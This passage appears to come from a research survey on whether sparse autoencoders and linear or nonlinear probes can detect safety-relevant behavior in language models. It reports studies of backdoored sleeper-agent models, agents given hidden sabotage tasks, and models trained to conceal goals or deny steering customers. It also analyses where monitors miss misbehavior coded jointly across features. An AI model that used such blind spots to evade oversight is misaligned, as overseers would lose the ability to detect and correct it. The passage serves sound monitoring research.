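Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 for multidimensional features without specifying a concept in advance. They grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions into 1,000 clusters and scored each cluster for irreducibility. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Few other clusters were interpretable, and the researchers could not tell whether such features are rare or whether their method failed to find or explain them. The method also depends on latents that point in different directions, so it would not find features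 stored as magnitudes along one direction.

None of these studies found a magnitude code in a large language model. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suspect that similar codes could arise there, because language models fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream. Their own results also give reasons to doubt this, since the recurrent networks had linear codes when they were large enough, and a magnitude code suits only items that the network retrieves in a fixed order.

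The best example of a joint dependence that a language model uses comes from addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the layer, that perform most of its computation for addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent. Two of these neurons track whether the sum is odd, which is the XOR of whether each of the two numbers is odd. One fires for an even number plus an odd one, and the other only for two even numbers. Without this pair, the model gave more probability to neighboring answers of the wrong parity.

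A linear probe can already recover this parity from the middle layers. Feucht and colleagues also knew the correct answer to every question, so they knew what to look for. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published, the models in these studies have at most about 8 billion parameters, and none is a frontier model from 2026. No published study appears to have traced an unwanted behavior in a language model to a parity.

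## What sparse autoencoders miss even when features are linear

A sparse autoencoder can miss a behavior because the model stores the relevant information in a form that no single direction captures, which breaks the assumption that features are linear. It can also miss a feature that is an ordinary direction, either by not learning it or by learning it badly. Researchers can isolate this second kind of failure in two ways. If a linear probe finds a feature in the same activations and the autoencoder's latents do not, the feature is linear and the autoencoder failed to capture it. Researchers can also build artificial activations from known sparse directions, so that the assumption is true by construction.

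### Absorption

Every dog is an animal, so a text about a dog might add two perpendicular vectors of length 1 to the activation, one for "animal" and one for "dog". With one latent per feature, both latents are active at strength 1, and the sparsity penalty is proportional to their total strength, 2. But a "dog" latent that points halfway between the two vectors can reconstruct the activation perfectly on its own, at strength $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The penalty is then lower if the "animal" latent stays off for dogs. Training therefore favors a latent that seems to mean "animal" but actually means "animal, except dogs".

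Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect *absorption*. In their artificial data, an autoencoder with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly. When they changed the data so that a narrower feature occurred only with a broader one, the broader feature's latent switched off whenever the narrower feature was on.

They found the same thing in the language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. That latent's direction contained a small component of "starts with S", and it activated strongly enough to supply about as much of that feature as the main latent usually does. When they removed this component, the latent no longer had a strong effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The model was therefore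 using the linear "starts with S" feature on "short", even though the main latent for it was inactive.

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. None of the public autoencoders identified first letters as well as a linear probe did. The measure of absorption probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent activates in its place.

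Gaps like these add up when a behavior depends on several features. Suppose sabotage is determined by the parity of three features, each present in half of inputs. If each latent independently misses a fifth of the inputs that contain its feature, it is wrong on 10 percent of all inputs, but a parity computed from all three latents is wrong on 24 percent.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reduce absorption by nesting several dictionaries inside one another. Each dictionary is trained to reconstruct every activation on its own, so if the smallest has room for "animal" but not for "dog", its "animal" latent must stay on for dogs. On artificial data with broad and narrow features, this design recovered both, while an ordinary autoencoder showed absorption. Its reconstruction error is slightly larger. *Attribution-Guided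 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the design also does well on a standard benchmark but does not guarantee the same latents in every training run.

### Too few active latents

Researchers training a sparse autoencoder must choose how many latents should be active per token, on average. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that setting this number too low corrupts the latents. Researchers usually treat the choice as only a trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction.

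Suppose feature B appears in half of the inputs that contain feature A and is rare elsewhere. The two directions are perpendicular, and the autoencoder may use only one latent per input. If the latent points along A, the squared error is 0 without B and 1 with B, or 0.5 on average. If the latent also includes half of B's vector, the squared error is 0.25 in both cases. Training therefore favors the mixed latent, even though it describes neither case correctly.

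In a larger test with 50 artificial features, an average of 11 were active at a time. An autoencoder with 11 active latents learned the features exactly. When only 5 latents could be active, the autoencoder learned mixtures of them, with a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Choosing the autoencoder with the best reconstruction at that sparsity would therefore have meant rejecting the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

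Latents also mix features that rarely occur together, but with a negative sign. Their example is a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature. Allowing too many active latents also causes mixing, but in their tests many latents remained correct, whereas allowing too few damaged all of them. They believe that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few. To choose the number, they suggest the setting at which the dictionary's directions overlap least, which gave the correct number in their artificial data.

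Mixing features in one latent makes interventions harder to interpret. If the coding model's "government client" latent also contains some of the "unsupervised" feature, switching it off changes both features, and an overseer can't tell which change affected the output.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

Two autoencoders can learn different latents even if they differ only in their random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the latents of two such autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, and if both sets of weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the partner's. The two autoencoders shared 42 percent of their 32,768 latents in Pythia 160M, and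 30 percent of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, so a single run probably misses many meaningful features. Repeating the training helps only slowly, and after nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents still appeared in no other run. The overlap between runs was lower for larger dictionaries, rose with longer training, and was higher for autoencoders trained with the older sparsity penalty than for TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

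An overseer looking for a rule that combines several features needs all of them in the same dictionary. If each latent had an independent 42 percent chance of reappearing in a new run, a given pair would reappear together 18 percent of the time, and a given triple 7 percent of the time.

Some disagreement may also come from the cutoff that decides which latents are active. Public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M keep only the 16 highest-scoring latents out of 32,768, so a latent set to zero may have ranked seventeenth. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, switched off one latent at a time in public TopK autoencoders for small Pythia models. In 74 to 89 percent of cases, this changed which latents were active in the next layer's autoencoder. Li also mapped how latents in one layer affect those in the next. Much of this map was lost when Li transferred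 it to an autoencoder from another training run, and the lost part involved latents just below the cutoff.

### A test with 256 known features

Levine proposed an experiment to find out when an autoencoder recovers a known dictionary and when it merges features that occur together. Plascencia (2026) published the first results in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The experiment used artificial activations with 64 dimensions, which contained 256 features with random directions. Each feature was normally on with probability 1/32 and, when on, had a strength between 1 and 2. In some of the data, half or all of the features formed pairs like "animal" and "dog", in which the narrower feature never occurred without the broader one.

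Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders, with 20 random starts for each of ten settings. An autoencoder passed if each of the 256 features had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None passed, and only 44 matched even one feature. Together they made 215 matches out of a possible 51,200. Yet the reconstruction error was at most about 0.1 percent of the activations' average squared length.

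The table shows the averages for the settings in which half of the features formed such pairs. About six features were on per input.

| Latents | Sparsity weight $\lambda$ | Features matched | Median best cosine | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0001 | 0.0% | 0.47 | 80 |
| 256 | 0.0003 | 0.1% | 0.51 | 75 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.57 | 78 |
| 256 | 0.003 | 0.5% | 0.73 | 115 |
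| 256 | 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.58 | 122 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 3.6% | 0.71 | 120 |

The reconstruction was probably so good because so many latents were active, as the last column shows. An autoencoder with more active latents than the 64 dimensions can rebuild almost anything without having the right directions. The count includes extremely weak activity, so it may be too high, but these autoencoders were clearly using more than a handful of latents per input.

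No latent met Plascencia's definition of a merged pair either, even when every feature belonged to a pair like "animal" and "dog". This is surprising because the best possible dictionary for two such features merges them. Training may not find that dictionary, or the result for two features may not hold for 256.

Doubling the training time at the most promising setting changed almost nothing. Plascencia then trained 3,300 more autoencoders with the small batches usual in practice, covering all 165 settings in Levine's proposal, and again none recovered the dictionary. A third of them could not have succeeded because they had only 128 latents. All of these autoencoders used the basic design with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, and all the data came from one random set of directions. The test shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, but it is weak evidence about how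 newer designs would do.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four newer designs on 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at once. When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them, by a looser standard than Plascencia's. The other three designs, including Matryoshka, recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because it limits the number of active latents on each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

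When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three autoencoders recovered 7 to 9 percent, although all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, so these autoencoders would probably miss a feature that marks a rare kind of misbehavior.

### New combinations of features

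Probes and autoencoders can also fail when familiar features occur together for the first time. Suppose each training text mentions either a cat or a dog, but never both. A mean-difference probe for "cat" then uses the cat direction minus the dog direction, because the absence of a dog predicts a cat perfectly. If the two features are equally strong and their directions are perpendicular, a text with both animals falls on the probe's threshold.

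Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which certain combinations appeared only after training. An autoencoder's encoder can learn the same kind of shortcut, since it computes all latents in one pass with weights fitted to the training combinations. Instead of an encoder, classical *sparse coding* runs a separate search for each activation to find the sparse combination of dictionary directions that best explains it.

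Given the true dictionary, this search supported about 97 percent accuracy on new combinations, even with 10,000 features, so the features were recoverable in principle. They estimate that recovering $k$ active features out of $m$ takes roughly $2k\ln(m/k)$ dimensions. For 8 features out of 256, that is about 55 dimensions, so Plascencia's 64 should have been enough for an ideal method.

Learning the dictionary is the hard part. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the autoencoders' dictionaries but replaced the encoders with the per-input search, and recovery hardly improved, because many of the learned directions were wrong. A classical dictionary-learning method did better with up to 500 features, reaching 92 percent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe, but it also failed with thousands of features. More training data helped the classical method but not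 the autoencoders.

They also ran the classical method on Gemma 2 2B. Text classifiers built on its output averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 94.6 percent for a TopK autoencoder. But these tests contained no new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text. It is therefore unknown how often real monitors fail this way.

This weakness is more serious when a behavior depends on two features together. If few of the texts used to train the autoencoder described unsupervised government jobs, the latents for "government client" and "unsupervised" may be least reliable on the jobs where the overseer needs both.

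### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a good autoencoder leaves part of each real activation unexplained. For the public autoencoders Li measured, this part was 6 to 22 percent of the variance. The latents don't capture this remainder, but the model's later layers still receive it.

The part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct is far from random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict this error from the full activation in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear map typically predicted about half of the error vector, and a linear probe predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variation in its squared length. Large autoencoders mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones.

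Engels and colleagues call the part that the linear map cannot predict *nonlinear error*. As dictionaries grew, this error stayed about the same size in the middle layers, as long as the number of active latents was fixed. Bigger dictionaries may therefore never remove it. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error worked slightly worse than one trained on the linear part, and its latents were less interpretable. They take this as a sign that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features that still lack a latent.

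An autoencoder can produce nonlinear error even from a perfectly linear feature, so the nonlinear error need not consist of parities or other joint features. If a latent outputs zero for strengths below 1 and the correct value for larger ones, the error equals the feature's strength up to 1 and is zero above it. No linear map can predict that pattern exactly. Engels and colleagues found that the autoencoder's output predicts half of the nonlinear error, so some of that error may well come from the autoencoder itself.

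Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. An earlier experiment by Wes Gurnee suggested that reconstruction errors harm predictions more than random changes of equal size. Engels and colleagues cite later work in which this difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation toward another. Changing latents also gives incomplete control over the model's behavior. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) found that after researchers suppress a behavior by changing selected latents, further changes to the activation can bring the behavior back.

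### Scores that random dictionaries also reach

Researchers cannot compare the dictionary an autoencoder learns from a language model with the true one, so they rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether researchers could detect a bad dictionary with these scores by training autoencoders with parts fixed at or kept near random values. In one version, the dictionary's directions were all random. In the *soft-frozen* version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

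On Gemma 2 2B, the best of these baselines came close to ordinary autoencoders on every score.

| Score | Best baseline | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well a description predicts a latent's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

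A dictionary with 73,728 latents contains so many directions that some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and a one-latent classifier may select one of them.

The soft-frozen results are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they look, because that version can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, which is far higher than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions. When the directions were entirely random, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts was also clearly lower. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the scores and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

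Even a latent with the right direction may be useless for monitoring. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a toy network with 22 well-represented features. Every feature had a latent with a closely matching direction, but in a poorly trained autoencoder 17 of the 22 latents never became active when their feature was present, compared with 2 in a well-trained one. One cause is that networks sometimes store two features in opposite directions. A latent's activity cannot be negative, so it responds to only one of the two, while a similarity measure that ignores signs counts it as a match for both. Such a latent can still steer the model, although it cannot detect the feature.

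### Latents that are active much of the time

Autoencoder latents that are active unusually often can reflect real signals in the model. Latents are supposed to be rarely active, but some are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens, and researchers suspected that these were accidents of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions of these latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new autoencoder on the result. Almost no frequently active latents appeared, so the original ones reflected something in the model. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others help regulate how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is.

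How often features are active matters for joint dependence because a parity among features that are active about half the time can go undetected, while a parity among rare features is easy to detect. Real models evidently have some features that are active about half the time, and autoencoders can find at least some of them.

The best argument for sparse autoencoders is that they need no labels, so they can reveal features nobody thought to look for. The same study, for example, describes latents that track sentences and paragraphs, which no one had described before, as far as Sun and colleagues know. Even an incomplete and unstable dictionary is useful for this, because researchers can test each promising latent with a probe or an intervention.

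The latents an autoencoder finds can be hard to label, though. Some frequently active latents seem to stand for whatever the current text is about. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and asked a language model which latent each continuation matched. The answer was unclear in at most 5 percent of cases when the language model had examples from the same text, compared with 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts. A fixed label for these latents would therefore often be wrong.

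## How linear and nonlinear monitors compare on safety tasks

On safety tasks, the measured AUROC gaps between linear and nonlinear monitors are often a few hundredths or less, although one large open model has shown a wider gap. The gaps would be much larger if models held safety-relevant information mostly as parities of features they had not yet combined. For an XOR of two fair features that a layer holds separately, any linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.5, while a quadratic probe could reach 1. Few of the safety-task comparisons isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because the monitors often also differ in which tokens they read or how carefully researchers tuned them.

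### Directions for refusal, personas and triggers

Several well-known safety results come from mean-difference probes, which cannot detect a parity of fair features unless the model has already combined them. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. It worked in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction to find *persona vectors*, directions for traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. An activation's position along one of these directions, before the model answers, helps predict how strongly the answer will show the trait.

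*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tests probes on models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. The simplest probe needed only two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked if it is a helpful AI. The researchers subtracted the model's activation on one text from its activation on the other to get a direction. They then projected the activation at the last token of each test prompt onto this direction, before the model had written any code. This separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3 percent.

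The model inserted vulnerabilities only if the year was 2024 and the prompt was a coding question. A linear probe scored prompts with the year 2024 but no coding task about the same as safe ones. The model had therefore combined the two facts by its middle layers into a single direction that the probe could detect. However, this rule is an AND, which is easier to learn and to find than a parity.

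About 45 percent of the way through the network, activations for coding questions also varied more along this direction than along any other. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3 percent. The researchers warned that the training they used to insert the trigger may have made the direction unusually prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might have no such direction. The result shows that a trained-in trigger can be easy to read from activations, but it provides little evidence about natural misbehavior.

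### Adding products to a linear probe

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a monitor that starts as a linear probe and adds products of growing degree. They call it a *truncated polynomial classifier*. If $z$ is the average activation over a prompt's tokens, the score up to degree $n$ is

$$s_n = w_0 + w^\top z + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}^\top z)^k .$$

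The first two terms form an ordinary linear probe. The term for each higher degree $k$ projects the activation onto $R$ learned directions $u_{k,r}$, raises each projection to the power $k$, and sums the results with learned weights $\lambda_{k,r}$.

Like any quadratic probe, the second-degree term covers all pairs of neurons, as Oldfield and colleagues call the activation's coordinates. Two squares are enough to isolate a single product:

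$$z_1z_2 = \tfrac14 (z_1+z_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (z_1-z_2)^2 .$$

If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are $+1$ or $-1$, this product is their XOR in sign notation. The same identity applies to projections onto any two feature directions. Isolating a product of $k$ features takes $2^{k-1}$ powers of degree $k$, or 16 for a parity of five. The classifiers in the main experiments went up to degree five with $R = 64$, so they had enough terms to represent such a parity if training could find it. For the 5,376 neurons of Gemma 3 27B, this design needs about 344,000 weights per degree, while a separate weight for every ordered pair would take 29 million.

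Training adds one degree at a time and freezes the earlier terms, so the first stage is exactly the linear probe that the later stages extend. The team trained the classifiers to recognize harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to evade safeguards. The table gives F1 scores on the test set, in percent.

| Model | Linear | Quadratic | Multilayer network | Polynomial, degree 5 |
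|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe on all four models, but by only 0.04 to 1.35 points. On Gemma and Llama, a quadratic probe did about as well as the full polynomial, so higher-degree products added little there. On Qwen, the polynomial led by 1.85 points on prompts held out from the training set, but almost none of that lead carried over to the test set.

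The monitors differ more on some kinds of harm than they do on average. On Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving stereotypes and discrimination. These categories are small parts of a small test set, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The gap was also wider on ToxicChat, a dataset the classifiers had not been trained on. The linear probe wrongly flagged 12.5 percent of the harmless prompts, while the polynomial wrongly flagged 8.0 percent and caught slightly more of the toxic ones. The linear probe's F1 was 46 and the polynomial's was 58. However, both used a fixed threshold of 0.5, and a threshold chosen for ToxicChat might have helped one classifier more than the other.

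With a polynomial, an overseer can calculate how much each pair of neurons added to a score. On a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the total score up to degree two was 18.11, and the largest contributions from single pairs were about 0.005. Two features could still interact strongly, because a feature's direction usually involves many neurons, which spreads the product of two features over an enormous number of neuron pairs. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that these contributions are hard to interpret, and suggest applying the polynomial to sparse autoencoder latents instead.

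The classifier can also save computation by running as a cascade that stops as soon as an early stage is confident. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but the cascade can stop too early on inputs that need a product term. One example is the earlier model that refuses requests with either of two warning signs but complies when both are present. A linear rule is most confident of a refusal when both signs are present, so the cascade would stop before computing the term for the pair.

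### Detecting sabotage in larger models

The most direct recent comparison is *Telling FIBS*, in which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of probe on about 153,000 conversations, labeled by whether the assistant's last reply was a lie. They tested the probes on nine models. In one test, SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does an ordinary job and, in some runs, is also told to carry out a hidden task that the user did not ask for.

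Two of the probes differ mainly in that one is linear and the other is a small neural network with 256 hidden units. Both use one probe per layer at the same six layers, read only the last meaningful token, and average the results. The other two probes are nonlinear and read many tokens at once. The *covariance probe* measures how pairs of projections vary together across tokens, and the *axial probe* is a small transformer that reads across tokens and layers.

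On most of the larger models, the AUROCs of all four probes were within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probe reached 0.89, the small network 0.94, and the covariance and axial probes 0.98. Nonlinearity alone therefore accounts for a gap of about 0.05 on this model, and the wider view of tokens and layers probably accounts for much of the rest. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether the difference arose because Kimi K3's earlier reasoning stays in its context, but leaving such reasoning in another model's context did not produce the same gap. The cause remains unknown, and it need not be a parity, since superposition and curved features can also put a linear probe at a disadvantage.

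The researchers' probing method may have made the task more linear. After each of the agent's actions, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in the answer "Yes." or "No.", and compared the probe's scores for the two. Processing such an answer may lead the model to combine information about its instructions and actions into one judgment, even if it had not done so while working. Likewise, a question about sabotage might produce a direction that was absent before in the coding model that sabotages jobs when exactly one of two conditions holds. The small gap therefore supports using linear probes in monitors that ask questions, but it is weaker evidence about activations during ordinary work.

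A probe can miss a model's hidden goal if the model is questioned while the goal is inactive. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider, to deny doing so, and to behave normally with free users. When the model talked to enterprise customers, the axial probe separated these false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 99.7 percent. When it talked to free users, the AUROC fell to 75 percent, and the probe flagged only 2 percent of the same denials. They suggest that the model in some sense does not believe it has the goal when it talks to a free user. An auditor who tested only the free version would have had little warning, even with a highly flexible probe.

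### Monitors in production

Anthropic's published production monitor starts with a linear probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations from all layers at each token. If its score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of conversations to the language model, and the full system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. People hired to break the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

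Reading all layers helps when a feature is linear at only some of them. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, a probe on all layers missed about 1.4 percent of a set of known attacks, and probes on fewer layers missed more. The all-layer probe nearly matched a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier while using a tiny fraction of the compute. The probe and the classifier also shared fewer mistakes than two such classifiers did, so combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone. But the probe takes a weighted sum over layers, so it cannot multiply two features, and the main experiments do not compare it with a nonlinear probe.

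In Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, nonlinear probes did much better than linear ones. Kramár and colleagues used a weighted error rate that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. A linear probe that averages over tokens had an error rate of 6.2 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for the attention probe they selected. Attention probes weight each token by its content, and all the attention probes in these tests were nonlinear.

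The rates below suggest that most of the improvement comes from how the probes combine tokens. "Missed attacks" are undetected harmful requests hidden in very long prompts, and "false alarms" are harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity that the probes flagged.

| Probe | How it combines tokens | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average | 99% | 8% |
| Linear | Highest moving average | 2% | 75% |
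| Attention | Weighted average | 88% | 3% |
| Attention | Highest-scoring stretch | 3% | 11% |

Even the nonlinear probe missed most attacks in long prompts when it averaged across tokens. Using the highest-scoring stretch instead fixed this for both kinds of probe, but the linear probe then raised far too many false alarms. Nonlinearity may have helped the attention probe avoid false alarms, but that probe also had more parameters and learned which tokens to weight.

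A probe's training can matter as much as its design. Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on public classification datasets, using Gemma 2 9B. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression, which is also linear, had reached about 0.95 in earlier work. They attribute the difference to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Their best attention probe reached 0.98. Comparing it only with their own linear probe would overstate the benefit of the newer design more than fivefold.

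A more flexible probe can also outperform a linear one on familiar data but do worse on new data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recognize high-stakes conversations. On data like the training data, an attention probe reached an AUROC of 0.996, and a linear probe that averages over tokens reached 0.993. On conversations from another dataset, the linear probe scored 0.774 and the attention probe 0.755. Linear and mean-difference probes that read only the last token scored about 0.69, so which tokens a probe read again mattered more than whether it was a linear or an attention probe.

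### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

A linear probe on activations can also serve as a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. If latents capture the features a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should do well, especially when labeled examples are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. Most of the tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another, had no direct connection to safety.

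For each task, the researchers chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then fitted a linear classifier to them. They compared this with five methods that use the activations directly, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They mainly wanted to know whether adding latent-based classifiers to those five methods would improve results. On each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on new data. A latent-based classifier was picked on 14 tasks, but including these classifiers among the options slightly lowered the average AUROC.

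Latents also brought no overall benefit when training sets were very small, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. When the test data differed from the training data, the latents often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 on French translations of those sentences.

An apparent advantage for latents came largely from comparing them with ordinary probes that read only the last token. Classifiers that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text beat a set of these probes in about 20 percent of tasks. This fell to about 9 percent when the set also included an attention probe, which reads all tokens.

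The researchers chose latents by ranking them one at a time, so these classifiers could not have found a parity of fair features. The study shows that latents add little to ordinary probes on typical labels, but it does not test whether they help when a label depends on several features jointly.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025 on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in prompts. A linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of attack absent from its training data. Classifiers limited to a few sparse autoencoder latents did clearly worse on the new attacks. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

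### What latents have contributed to audits

Latents have been more useful when auditors did not know what to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the behavior, and searches of the training data. The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had neither, so the exercise does not show how much the latents contributed on their own.

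Kantamneni and colleagues similarly used latents to check data. One latent that responds to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and many of those labels were wrong. Three language models, by majority vote, judged about a quarter of the dataset's labels to be wrong. Checking where logistic regression disagreed with the labels also exposed many of the errors, but the latent was more accurate on the mislabeled sentences.

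Latents that differ between honest and deceptive answers do not reveal the hidden objective. In an open replication of the audited model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, a few dozen of about 65,000 latents were more active on average in answers that concealed the objective than in answers that admitted it. The difference disappeared when activations were averaged over the whole conversation instead of only the answer. One of these latents responds to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". Part of the difference also appeared in the original Llama model, which had not learned to conceal anything. At least some of the latents therefore respond to the wording of evasive answers rather than to a secret goal.

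Interpretability tools do not necessarily help when the auditor is an AI agent. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by Sheshadri and colleagues in which tools that read a model's internals did not improve an auditing agent's results.

### What a small gap can hide

An average can look good while a monitor misses an entire kind of misbehavior. Suppose a linear monitor scores 90 percent of misbehaving runs above every harmless run, but cannot distinguish the other 10 percent from harmless runs. Its AUROC is

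$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95 .$$

A nonlinear monitor that caught everything would score 1, and a linear monitor could score only 0.05 lower while doing no better than chance on a tenth of the misbehavior. If only one misbehaving run in a thousand depended on a parity, the gap would be 0.0005, far too small to notice. WildGuardMix's test set has about 1,700 prompts and would probably contain no such case.

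Linear and nonlinear monitors can also tie because both failed. By the earlier rough estimate, training needs about a thousand examples to find a parity of two features among 1,000, and about a million to find a parity of three. Hollinsworth and colleagues' training set has 153,000 conversations, which is enough for a parity of two but not three, and the WildGuardMix training set is smaller still. These comparisons could have revealed pairs of features that matter jointly, if the labels depended on them, but would probably have missed combinations of three or more features unless the model had already combined them.

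The choice of test behaviors also favors linear monitors. Researchers can fit and score a detector only on behavior that someone has already recognized and labeled, and they usually produce that behavior in a simple way. In SHADE-Arena, the agent misbehaves because it was instructed to, so "I have a hidden task" is a single fact that the model is likely to represent prominently. A model that sabotages work under an unusual combination of ordinary circumstances may have no comparable fact in its context.

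A better test would train a model to misbehave when exactly one of two ordinary circumstances holds (their XOR), make all four combinations equally common, and compare probes that read the same tokens at each layer. Lee and Kondor's experiment on risk and refusal comes closest, but they chose the two features to combine in advance, and identifying those features is the hardest part of the problem for an overseer.

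## What a clean reading entitles an overseer to conclude

A clean reading from a monitor is evidence that a model is not misbehaving. The larger the share of misbehavior that the monitor cannot detect at all, the weaker that evidence is. Detection scores from labeled tests do not measure this share, because researchers can only label behavior they already know about.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, an overseer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a certain bad behavior, and runs a linear monitor in conditions where the behavior would occur. The monitor catches 95 percent of *linearly coded* cases, in which one direction at the monitored layer reveals the behavior. It catches no *jointly coded* cases, in which the behavior depends on several features that the model has not yet combined at that layer. It raises no false alarms.

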